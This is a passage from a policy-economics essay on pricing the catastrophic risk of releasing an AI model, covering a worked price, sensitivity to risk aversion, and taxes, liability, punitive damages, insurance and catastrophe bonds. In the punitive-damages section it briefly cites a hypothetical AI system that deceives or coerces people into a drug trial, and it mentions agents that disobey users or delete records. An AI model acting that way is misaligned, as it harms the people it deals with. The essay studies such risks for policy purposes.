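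The case for an ambiguity premium rests on people's actual preferences. Kousky and colleagues note that a government that respected people's dislike of unclear odds would pay more to prevent a climate catastrophe. A charge that left out the premium would not fully compensate people for a risk they never agreed to take. Ignoring public fears can also be expensive. Bizet and Lévêque suggest that a better estimate of public opposition might have avoided the waste of Superphénix, a French reactor that shut down in 1996 after ten years of operation and intense protests.

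There are also good reasons to leave it out. If only the most pessimistic risk model counts, anyone can raise the price by publishing a more pessimistic one, however strong the evidence against it. Withholding a release also has uncertain consequences, since the AI model might have helped to stop an epidemic. An analyst who has already chosen cautious probabilities would count the same uncertainty twice.

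For AI, the premium for not knowing the odds is probably smaller than the other uncertainties in the price. Using only the concerned group's forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, instead of averaging it with the skeptical group's, would roughly double the expected loss, while changing γ from 2 to 4 multiplies the price of a 90% loss by 37. A regulator could reasonably charge the price at the average probability and separately publish the price at the higher one, so that people can see how much not knowing the odds adds.

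## Adding the parts: a worked price for one release

The price of a release is the sum of its ordinary harm, expected catastrophic loss and risk premium. This example adds them up for an imaginary model that a developer plans to offer for one year in the United States. The risks are invented, so the total is not an estimate for any real system.

The US statistics agency BEA (2026) puts personal consumption at $20.96 trillion in 2025, which the example rounds to $20 trillion a year. The release causes $500 million of ordinary harm, compared with the world without it. It also adds to the risk of three catastrophes, each of which lowers consumption for one year:

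- a loss of $100 billion, with an added probability of 1 in 1,000
- a loss of half of consumption, with an added probability of 1 in 100,000
- a loss of 90% of consumption, with an added probability of 1 in a million

We assume that people share each loss in proportion to what they consume and, for now, that nobody dies. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives $100 million, $100 million and $18 million, so the expected catastrophic loss is $218 million.

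The multiplier from the previous section turns each expected loss into the amount people would pay to avoid the risk. The multipliers for the three losses are 1.005, 2 and 10 at γ = 2, and 1.01, 4.67 and 370 at γ = 4.

| | Expected loss | Payment at γ = 2 | Payment at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $100 billion | $100 million | $101 million | $101 million |
| Loss of half | $100 million | $200 million | $467 million |
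| Loss of 90% | $18 million | $180 million | $6,660 million |
| Catastrophe term | $218 million | $481 million | $7,228 million |
| Price with ordinary harm | $718 million | $981 million | $7,728 million |

At γ = 2, the price is just under $1 billion, or about $2.90 per American, and half of it covers ordinary harm. At γ = 4, it is $7.7 billion, or about $23 per American. The 90% loss accounts for only 8% of the expected catastrophic loss but 92% of the catastrophe term at γ = 4. With the EPA's γ of 1.24, the catastrophe term would be about $313 million.

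### Which input drives the price

The next table shows the price, in billions of dollars, when one input at a time is multiplied or divided by ten. The baseline price is 0.98 at γ = 2 and 7.7 at γ = 4.

| Input | γ = 2, a tenth | γ = 2, ten times | γ = 4, a tenth | γ = 4, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 0.53 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Chance of losing $100 billion | 0.89 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
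| Chance of losing half | 0.80 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Chance of losing 90% | 0.82 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 67.7 |

At γ = 2, ordinary harm affects the price most, and it is also the best-documented input. The chance of losing half of consumption comes next, closely followed by the chance of losing 90%. At γ = 4, the chance of losing 90% matters far more than any other input and can move the price from $1.7 billion to $68 billion.

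That probability is also the hardest to estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a lack of historical data and realistic tests for AI risks in general, and this lack is worst for a disaster that would ruin almost everyone.

The size of the worst loss matters about as much as its probability. If the third catastrophe destroyed 95% of consumption instead of 90%, its part of the price at γ = 4 would rise from $6.7 billion to $53 billion. If it destroyed 80%, its part would fall to $0.8 billion. Nobody can forecast an unprecedented collapse precisely enough to choose among these figures. At γ = 2, losses of 95%, 90% and 80% would add $380 million, $180 million and $80 million to the price, a range that a regulator could accept.

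Errors in the probabilities don't cancel out, either. Suppose an analyst thinks the three probabilities are equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. Their average is (0.1 + 1 + 10)/3, or 3.7 times the middle estimate. The payment is proportional to the probability, so the price at γ = 2 should be $2.3 billion. An analyst who used the middle estimates would charge less than half of that.

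### When a catastrophe kills people

Many people would not survive a year on a tenth of their usual consumption. If the third catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, its part of the price would be $3.4 billion at a VSL of $10 million, or $4.8 billion at the US Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, regardless of γ.

Under the previous section's cap, a survivor's loss over a year never counts as worse than a death. In the example, the cap takes effect once γ exceeds about 3.7. At γ = 4, it cuts the price from $7.7 billion to $4.5 billion.

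Deaths in the milder catastrophes may affect the price more than the choice of γ does. Raising γ from 1.24 to 2 adds $168 million. If the catastrophe that halves consumption also killed 1% of Americans, those deaths would add $340 million, which is more than the $200 million for lost consumption at γ = 2. If the $100 billion disaster were an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the deaths would add $1 billion and double the total price. An analyst with limited time should therefore estimate the deaths in the likelier catastrophes before refining γ.

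*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) points out that multiplying the VSL by a country's whole population can give more than the present value of 40 years of that country's output. That does not rule out using the VSL here, because the release adds only a small risk for each person.

### Checking for double counting

The $500 million of ordinary harm might come from a simulation of cyberattacks. If the simulation includes attacks that cost $100 billion, its average already contains the $100 million expected loss from the first catastrophe. The analyst should either remove those attacks from the simulation or add only the risk premium on them, which at γ = 2 is about $0.5 million.

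The probabilities of catastrophes can also overlap. Survey respondents often estimate the chance of losing *at least* a given amount, as they did in Pindyck's survey on climate damage. If 1 in 100,000 is the chance of losing half of consumption or more, it already includes the one-in-a-million chance of losing 90%. Removing the overlap from both milder catastrophes lowers the price here by only about $21 million at γ = 2, but the correction would be large if the probabilities were closer together.

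A multiplier on top of a VSL causes a bigger error. In Martin and Pindyck's model of pandemics, a life is worth seven times what a person consumes over a lifetime, so a disaster that kills 5% of people costs 7 × 5%, or 35%, of lifetime consumption. That figure is the same for every γ. They then ask what loss of consumption for everyone would be equally bad, and find 26% at γ = 2 and 21% at γ = 4. Multiplying each percentage by the multiplier for a loss of that size gives 35% again:

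26% × 1.35 = 35% at γ = 2

21% × 1.65 = 35% at γ = 4

The 35% therefore already includes the risk premium. An analyst who treated it as an ordinary loss of consumption and applied the multiplier at γ = 4 would overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

Regulators may also charge several developers for the same catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies that share one hazard, with an illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe if they all proceed at full speed for 18 months. Charging each company for the full 75% would bill them for a total of 225%. In the example priced here, three rivals might release similar models, any one of which could by itself cause the loss of half of consumption. If each paid for the full 1 in 100,000 risk, they would pay $600 million in total at γ = 2 for a risk priced at $200 million.

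A regulator can catch this error by adding up the probabilities it has charged for in a year and comparing the sum with a forecast of the yearly risk from AI as a whole. Fifty releases at 1 in 100,000 each imply a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. If forecasters put that risk at 1 in 10,000, the charges are five times too high.

### Catastrophes that cannot be valued one at a time

Adding the payments for separate catastrophes can fail even when nothing is counted twice. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, explain why with a simple case. Two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today. Later it will be 1 if society prevents both catastrophes, 0.5 if it prevents one and 0.25 if it prevents neither. With γ = 2 and no discounting,

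well-being = −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later)

If society prevents neither catastrophe, well-being is −(1 + 4), or −5. To find what prevention is worth, suppose society gives up a share w of its consumption in both periods, and choose w so that well-being is still −5:

1. Preventing one catastrophe: (1 + 2)/(1 − w) = 5, so w = 40%.
2. Preventing both: (1 + 1)/(1 − w) = 5, so w = 60%.

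Preventing either catastrophe is worth 40% of consumption, but preventing both is worth 60%, less than the 80% sum, because society becomes poorer as it pays to prevent the first and each further sacrifice hurts more. Each threat also makes preventing the other more valuable. If only one catastrophe existed, preventing it would be worth 33%, because the future would be richer without the other.

Now suppose that preventing either one costs 35% of consumption. Both pass a separate cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%. But preventing both is a mistake:

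| Choice | Well-being |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

After society has paid for the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than it costs.

Martin and Pindyck extend this to any number of catastrophes that strike at random. If w is what society would pay to prevent one of them and τ is what prevention costs, both as shares of consumption, they define

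B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should prevent the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / product of the (1 + K)s

In Martin and Pindyck's phrase, benefits add but costs multiply. They apply this rule to seven threats, using numbers they call rough. At γ = 4, the amounts society would pay to prevent each threat alone sum to 91% of consumption, but it would pay only 44% to prevent all seven. At γ = 2, society should prevent five of the threats and accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At γ = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though preventing any one of those three alone would be worth more than it costs.

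The result holds only if γ is above 1 and costs are treated as a share of the level of consumption. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that the ordinary cost-benefit test would work if prevention and catastrophes both changed the growth rate instead.

For a single release, adding the three payments causes negligible error, because even at γ = 4 the catastrophe term in the example is 0.04% of consumption, too little to make anyone noticeably poorer. Other threats would raise the price slightly. If people pay this year to avoid the release's risks next year, when an unrelated disaster has a 1% chance of halving consumption, the catastrophe term rises by 1% at γ = 2 and by 7% at γ = 4.

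The problem becomes serious when a government considers halting all frontier AI. A halt might cost several percent of consumption, and adding up hundreds of separately calculated prices could make the halt look better than it is. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces many small threats. Preventing any one of them alone is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, but society should prevent only 17 of them at γ = 2 and only 6 at γ = 4. A government would have to value a halt as one large policy, counting its lost benefits and avoided risks in the same calculation.

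### How to report the result

Current rules give analysts little guidance on how to calculate or present such a price. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 call for risk assessments of frontier AI but largely leave the method undefined. Two developers could therefore publish prices that differ tenfold for identical models, only because they chose different values of γ. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some frameworks require companies to explain in a model report why they deployed the model. The price and its inputs would fit naturally in that report.

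The report should give a range of prices. If all three probabilities in the example could be ten times too high or too low, the price runs from $0.55 billion to $5.3 billion at γ = 2, and from $1.2 billion to $73 billion at γ = 4. These ranges are too wide if the errors are independent, because the probabilities would rarely all be too high or all too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* avoids this problem by using repeated random draws from the experts' ranges to produce a full distribution of the total risk.

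Readers also need each scenario's share of the catastrophe term, so that anyone who distrusts the estimate for the 90% loss can see how much of the price depends on it. At γ = 2, the shares are 21% for the loss of $100 billion, 42% for the loss of half and 37% for the loss of 90%. At γ = 4, they are 1%, 6% and 92%.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends reporting expected loss separately from stressed loss, which is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. Stressed loss needs no probability because it tests whether an organization could withstand the event. In this example, the expected catastrophic loss is $218 million, but the stressed loss could be $10 trillion, far more than any developer could pay.

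A risk tolerance can also hide the size of the expected loss, which a price would show. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a fictional limit under which the chance of more than $500 million in damage must stay below 1% a year. The three catastrophes in the worked example would pass because their combined chance is about 0.1%, even though their expected loss is $218 million. A release with a 2% chance of losing $600 million would fail, although its expected loss is only $12 million.

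The most useful part of the report may be a list of the assumptions that would reverse the decision. Suppose that the release brings society $1.5 billion in benefits, after the developer's costs. At γ = 2 this exceeds the price by about $520 million, so the release looks worthwhile. Any one of these changes would reverse that:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value that reverses the decision |
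|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | $500 million | $1.02 billion |
| Chance of losing $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 160 |
| Chance of losing half | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 28,000 |
| Chance of losing 90% | 1 in a million | 1 in 260,000 |
| Risk aversion, γ | 2 | 2.75 |
| Duration of the catastrophic losses | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| Deaths if half of consumption is lost | None | 1.5% of the population |

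Increasing either of the two smallest probabilities about fourfold is enough to reverse the conclusion, and forecasters of AI risk disagree by far more than that. A developer that reported only a price of $981 million and a benefit of $1.5 billion would therefore make the conclusion look more certain than it is.

The report should also state when the price expires. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting a model after any material change to its training, tools or release method. It adds that comparing an open model with existing models on release day does not show how much harm it could do later, because users can remove its safety protections by training it further. The developer of an open-weight model would need to account for those modified versions in the original price.

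## Turning the estimate into a tax, a liability rule or an insurance premium

A developer has little reason to act on the estimated price unless someone charges it. A government could charge it as a tax, courts could award it as damages, or insurers could include it in a premium. These routes differ in how much of the catastrophe term the developer would pay, and in whether the charge would make the developer more careful or only raise money.

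### A tax before the harm or after it

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares a Pigouvian tax that an AI developer pays before release, equal to the harm a regulator expects, with one the developer pays afterwards, equal to the harm that actually occurs.

Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and has a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of damage to other people. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the release is not worthwhile. If the developer agrees with the regulator about the probability and can pay any bill, it will hold the model back under either tax, because it expects to pay $2 billion to earn $1 billion.

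The tax charged after harm fails if the developer can't pay it. Limited liability protects a company's owners from debts beyond what they invested, and Guerreiro and colleagues model it by capping the tax at the revenue from sales. With that cap, the developer in the example faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, or $10 million on average, and releases the model.

A tax charged before harm occurs still works under the cap. The cap matters only when expected harm exceeds revenue. The tax then takes all of the developer's revenue, so the developer gains nothing by releasing the model. This assumes that the developer charges users all that the model is worth to them, so that its revenue equals their benefit.

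Disagreement about the risk also undermines a tax charged after harm. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% expects to pay only $200 million, so it releases the model even if it could pay the full $200 billion. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic as everyone else, which seems reasonable, since pessimists are less likely to build the technology. A tax charged before release avoids most of this problem because the regulator sets it from its own estimate. But Guerreiro and colleagues point out in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that this tax would be hard to enforce, because developers would owe large sums for harm that may never happen.

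### Testing first, then deciding

Even the tax before harm can give a developer the wrong incentive when it decides how widely to test a model. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer can first offer the system to a limited group, and a larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful it is:

chance of learning = (testers / κ)^α

Here κ is the number of testers that guarantees an answer, and α is between 0 and 1. Each extra tester adds less information than the one before, but also exposes the public to more harm. The best number of testers, up to a maximum of κ, is

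testers = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1−α))

N is the population, and Λ is the future gain per person from the information divided by the present cost of adding one tester. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so its Λ is higher than the regulator's. Suppose κ is 1 million, α is 0.5, and the regulator's value of Λ × N / κ is 0.4. The regulator would choose 40,000 testers, while a developer with twice the regulator's Λ would choose 160,000.

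To correct this, a tax would have to vary with the developer's beliefs, which the regulator can't observe. If the regulator asked, developers would claim to be more pessimistic than they are in order to pay less. A single rate for all developers would be too low for the most optimistic ones and too high for the others. Limited liability causes a similar problem. In the 2025 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro and colleagues show that a developer generally tests on too many people when a cap limits its tax, because it no longer pays for all the harm the test does to others.

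They therefore propose that the regulator control the number of users directly:

1. If the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, the regulator allows full release. If not, it sets a maximum number of testers.
2. After the test, the regulator updates its estimate of the harm and either approves the release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

Every developer in the model is at least as eager to test as the regulator is and will use the full allowance, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of a developer limiting access in order to learn about risks.

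The regulator would still need a price to compare with the benefit. Guerreiro and colleagues use expected harm with no risk premium, but a regulator could add one without changing the procedure. It could just as easily add one to a tax charged before harm occurs. A tax charged after harm would have to exceed the damage to include a premium, and a bankrupt company would be even less able to pay that.

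Testing is much better at finding common harms than rare catastrophes. A trial with 40,000 users might show that an AI model gives bad medical advice, but it would almost certainly not produce an epidemic, so the regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much the AI model helps novices in a laboratory. The second step also works only if the developer can reverse the release. For an irreversible release, such as publishing an AI model's weights, the best policy in the economic model is to allow or forbid it at the start.

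### When a tax changes what the developer does

The developer of the hypothetical release priced in the previous section would owe $981 million at γ = 2. If it expects a profit of $2 billion and the charge is the same whatever it does, it will pay and release the same model, so the tax will only raise money.

A charge that falls as the model gets safer can also encourage the developer to install safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $150 million and halves the probability of all three catastrophes. It reduces the expected catastrophic loss by $109 million and the full catastrophe term by about $240 million. The developer would install the safeguard under a charge that includes the full catastrophe term, but would save money by skipping it under a tax on expected loss alone.

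The charge should also apply to every developer. Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A tax on all untested releases would reduce that disadvantage.

### Taxes by sector and the value of waiting

The same model may be harmless in one industry and dangerous in another. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that every sector of the economy can adopt and that may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back to the old technology. The tax that would make a sector adopt at the right time is

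yearly tax = μ × λ × η × (D − F) / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. D is the yearly damage to society, F is the part of that damage that falls on the firm, ρ is the discount rate and g is the technology's growth rate.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year, η is 50% and ρ is 4%. For a sector where the yearly damage would be three times output and firms would bear a third of it, the tax starts at 71% of output if the technology grows at 2.6% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8% and the tax to 30% of output. If the technology grows at 3.8% instead, the tax starts at five times output, which amounts to a ban. The formula is very sensitive to growth forecasts. The 20% is also only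 a rough figure, which Acemoglu and Lensman got by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt. Firms that expect little damage to themselves still adopt first, even if they would do the most damage to society. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a safer record, and letting the others choose freely. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could enforce such limits, at least roughly, but would lose that control if it published the weights.

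The society in the model is risk-neutral, yet it adopts the technology slowly. With the inputs above, and damages ranging from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. More powerful technology does more damage when it fails, and a sector that waits to adopt it can't be locked into using it.

The three-part price leaves out this value of waiting. Suppose an irreversible release has a 90% chance of bringing $1.5 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of doing $8 billion of harm. Releasing now is worth $550 million on average. If a year's delay would reveal which case is true and cost a tenth of the benefits, waiting is worth about $1.2 billion on average. A release can therefore be worth more than its price even when waiting a year would be better.

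A developer might wait voluntarily, because good news would reduce its tax, but a rival could take the market in the meantime. The argument for delay also assumes that people learn about the danger whether or not they use the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans, who models people as learning from use and concludes that faster adoption can be better if society can reverse it.

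### What a bankrupt developer cannot pay

Liability law already works somewhat like a tax after harm, since a court can order a company to pay for damage it caused, but the company can't pay more than it has. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it published its share prospectus in October 2026. The table shows what a developer with that sum would expect to pay for the three catastrophes in the previous section's example, if courts always held it fully liable.

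| | Expected loss | Part of the price at γ = 2 | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $100 billion | $100 million | $101 million | $100 million |
| Loss of half of US consumption | $100 million | $200 million | $1.3 million |
| Loss of 90% | $18 million | $180 million | $0.1 million |
| Total | $218 million | $481 million | $101 million |

Under liability, the developer would bear almost the whole expected cost of the smallest catastrophe and almost none of the other two. That amounts to about a fifth of the catastrophe term at γ = 2 and just over 1% at γ = 4. Even these shares may be too high, because Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing and its suppliers could compete with victims for the same money.

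A disaster would probably destroy the developer's market value too, which gives its owners another reason to be careful. But they would lose no more in a $10 trillion disaster than in one just large enough to ruin the company. Ordinary liability can therefore make a developer more careful about accidents it could survive, but it adds almost no incentive to prevent larger ones.

### Punitive damages in smaller cases

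In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, to hold developers liable for catastrophic risk. Courts would award them when a developer causes a smaller harm through conduct that also risked a catastrophe too large to compensate. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial uses deception or coercion to recruit participants. The injured participants can sue, and their case would be evidence that the developer released a system that might have done far worse.

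In simplified form, the sum needed is

punitive damages = expected harm that victims could never collect / chance of a smaller case

In the table, victims could never collect $117 million of the expected loss. If the same release has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit, the court would have to award $11.7 billion in that case to make the company bear the missing $117 million in expectation. To cover the whole catastrophe term, it would have to award $38 billion at γ = 2 and more than $700 billion at γ = 4. A company with $131 billion could pay only the first of these.

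This approach is attractive because developers would face the cost of catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happened. If they expected such awards, they would have a reason to fix flaws that could cause both small accidents and large ones. The court would also know more than a regulator did when the model was released, because it could examine an actual failure.

But a court would still have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, and the awards would be far larger than American law normally allows. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $50 million of harm, a punitive award of $11.7 billion would be 234 times the compensation. Lawyers could argue that the ratio should also count harm that might have happened, but that argument would be hard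 to sustain for a remote chance of a multitrillion-dollar loss.

Some catastrophes may also have no smaller version that leads to a lawsuit. If ten people try to make a virus with a model and all fail, nobody has an injury to sue over. Punitive damages are therefore more promising for an AI agent that often disobeys its users in small ways than for a weapon that works the first time.

### Making other developers pay the rest

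Under shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would pay whatever the responsible one could not. The US nuclear industry has a limited version of this. After a severe accident, the operator's insurance pays first, and then the owners of all large reactors contribute up to a fixed sum for each reactor. The two sources together provide about $16 billion.

Five AI developers with $131 billion each could together pay $655 billion, which would cover the smallest catastrophe in the example but less than 7% of the next smallest. Developers would have a strong reason to inspect one another and agree on common safety standards, since one company's mistake could ruin them all. They might also use those standards to keep out new competitors.

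Shared liability does little to make a developer more careful about its own release. In Tan's model of a race, a loss that falls on every developer, whoever causes it, has no effect on who deploys first. The scheme would therefore have to rely on inspection to make developers more careful, and without inspection it would mainly raise money for victims.

### What an insurer's premium contains

An insurer could collect part of the price in advance, and unlike most regulators it has its own money at stake. But an insurance premium is a poor measure of society's risk premium. The insurer's premium is the expected payout plus a loading, which covers its expenses, the return its investors require on the capital behind the policy, and a margin for error in its estimates.

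A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of paying $1 billion has an expected payout of $1 million a year. If the insurer holds the full $1 billion in reserve, and its investors want a return five percentage points above what the reserve earns, it must charge another $50 million a year. If it can pool the policy with many unrelated ones, it might need only $100 million of extra capital, which would reduce the capital charge to $5 million even though the danger to the public is the same.

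Society's risk premium depends on the share of their consumption the victims would lose, while an insurer's loading depends on its balance sheet and its other policies. A $1 billion loss spread over the whole country has a social risk premium close to zero, but an insurer's loading for it could be 50 times the expected payout. For a loss of half of US consumption, the social premium at γ = 2 equals the expected loss, but no insurer would sell a policy large enough to cover such a loss.

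A policy limit also removes the insurer's financial reason to care how far losses exceed that limit. An insurer that has promised at most $1 billion pays the same in a $1 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one. If the developer paid both the insurer's premium and a tax on the whole catastrophe term, it would pay twice for the part that insurance covers. The regulator should therefore deduct from the tax the expected loss that the insurer has taken on, but not the loading.

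### The market in 2026

Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. Guerreiro and colleagues cite efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A company whose policy includes these exclusions may have to buy separate coverage or bear the risk itself.

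In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policy may not provide enough coverage (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes reports that the company also thinks insurers may lack the expertise.

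This warning is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. The claim about capacity is easier to believe, since insurance can fall short even for ordinary legal claims. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised some customers indemnities (compensation for certain losses) with no upper limit.

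### Whether insurers can price the risk

People who expect insurers to manage AI risk can point to risks such as satellites and terrorism, which insurers began covering with little history of losses. An insurer can sell a one-year policy with a low limit, which doesn't require a forecast of the next century. It can raise the price after a near miss and require outside tests before renewing the policy. Those conditions might improve safety even if the estimate behind the premium were poor.

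Skeptics reply that catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn much from them. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, an insurer that charges nothing for it has a 90% chance of getting through a century without a claim, and it can undercut more careful competitors the whole time. Insurers also have limited liability, so they too can ignore losses beyond the point of bankruptcy. Pooling is less useful because thousands of companies may rely on the same model, and one flaw could cause all of their claims at once.

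The skeptics have the better argument about catastrophes. For smaller and more frequent harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, insurers should be able to learn quickly. They could then give a developer a financial reason to improve, if the premium depends on its safeguards. With a flat premium, insurance could make the developer less careful, because the insurer would pay for its mistakes.

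Developers may also buy too little coverage. A company that could escape most of a large debt through bankruptcy has little reason to pay for a policy that mainly protects its victims. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore include compulsory insurance among the measures that work better than damages alone when liability is limited. But if the law requires more coverage than insurers will sell, it effectively bans release.

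### Mutual insurance and catastrophe bonds

One proposal for increasing insurance capacity is a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. American nuclear utilities have one for damage to their own plants. AI developers know more about frontier models than outside insurers do, and as owners they would lose money if they approved a careless member. A mutual could inspect each member's safeguards and base the member's premium on what it finds.

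The mutual would be small. If five developers each contributed $5 billion, the fund could pay 25% of a $100 billion loss but only 0.25% of a $10 trillion one. It would also have very few members to spread the risk across, and they might learn each other's commercial secrets or hesitate to charge one another enough. The main benefit would come from the inspections, because the catastrophe term would influence a member's behavior only to the extent that the mutual's own capital was at risk.

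Another proposal is for developers to issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money, which a separate fund holds in safe assets, and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and investors lose that amount. Because the fund holds the money from the start, the developer's bankruptcy would not prevent payment.

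Suppose a developer issues $1 billion of bonds with a 1% yearly chance of a total loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but investors might demand $50 million a year above the safe return. If the developer adopted a safeguard that halved the risk, and investors believed it, the developer would pay less on its next bond. The bonds' market price would also give the public a continuous but imperfect signal of how dangerous investors thought the developer's models were.

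Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida hardly affects their other assets. A severe AI disaster might cause a stock market crash, so investors would demand a higher return on AI disaster bonds. This extra return would be closer to society's risk premium than an ordinary insurer's loading is, because, like society's premium, it is higher for losses that come in bad times. The bonds' terms would have to specify which disasters count and how to prove that a particular model caused one, and proving it could take years in court.

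The whole catastrophe bond market is worth only tens of billions of dollars. It could help cover the damage from a large cyberattack, but not the loss of half of a country's consumption. Bond prices also wouldn't reveal much about the risk of extinction, because investors don't care whether they lose money in a disaster that they expect would kill them.

A government could sell compulsory coverage for losses above what private insurers and investors will accept. If its fee reflected each model's risk, it would amount to a tax on expected harm and change developers' behavior in the same way. If every developer paid the same fee, it would help fund compensation but give them no reason to build safer models.

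## Deciding on a release without a single price

Every charge in the previous section depends on the probability of a catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates of that probability can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A regulator could instead ask how well a safeguard would have to work to be worth its cost, or directly limit an activity, a risk or a capability.

### Break-even analysis

An analyst who can't estimate how far a safeguard lowers the risk can still work out how far it would have to:

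break-even reduction in probability = cost of the safeguard / loss it would prevent

Circular A-4, the US guidance on cost-benefit analysis, recommends this method when agencies can't quantify a benefit. Shulman and Thornley's 1 in 1,600 was a figure of this kind.

The method works well when similar losses have been recorded. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The research organization RAND cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. Suppose AI agents could cause a similar outage, and limiting how fast they can act would cost US firms $50 million a year. Counting only the US losses, the limit is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an outage by one percentage point. If such outages would otherwise happen once a decade, the limit has to prevent one in ten,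 and engineers can judge whether that is realistic.

Other safeguards reduce the damage instead. RAND recommends that infrastructure operators keep a way to run without AI, although maintaining one can be expensive. A fallback that costs $50 million a year and cuts the loss per outage from $5 billion to $3 billion is worth having if the yearly chance of an outage is above 2.5%.

The table shows how far a $50 million safeguard would have to lower the probability of larger losses, using the consumption figures and multipliers from the worked price.

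| Loss prevented | Risk-neutral | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Half of US consumption | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 930,000 |
| 90% of US consumption | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 130 million |

The required reduction still depends on risk aversion, and in the last row it is so small that nearly any safeguard seems to pass. Break-even analysis is more useful for rejecting expensive safeguards. For a risk-neutral regulator, a safeguard that cost $100 billion a year would have to lower the yearly chance of losing half of consumption by one percentage point to break even. A regulator who thinks the total risk is smaller than that can reject the safeguard without settling on a probability.

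Brian Jackson and David Frelinger applied this logic to AI in a 2025 report for RAND. They asked what must be true for measures that prevent AI disasters, limit the damage or improve the response to be worth their cost. In 2026 another RAND study used break-even analysis to assess whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), the study tested various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Varying the assumptions is sensible, because a research program may help against many kinds of disaster. But any such calculation, like Jones's, depends on how much risk the research would remove.

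### A fee or a limit

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked whether a regulator should charge for an activity or set its quantity. The two work equally well if the regulator knows what the activity is worth to everyone, but their results differ when it has to choose before knowing this.

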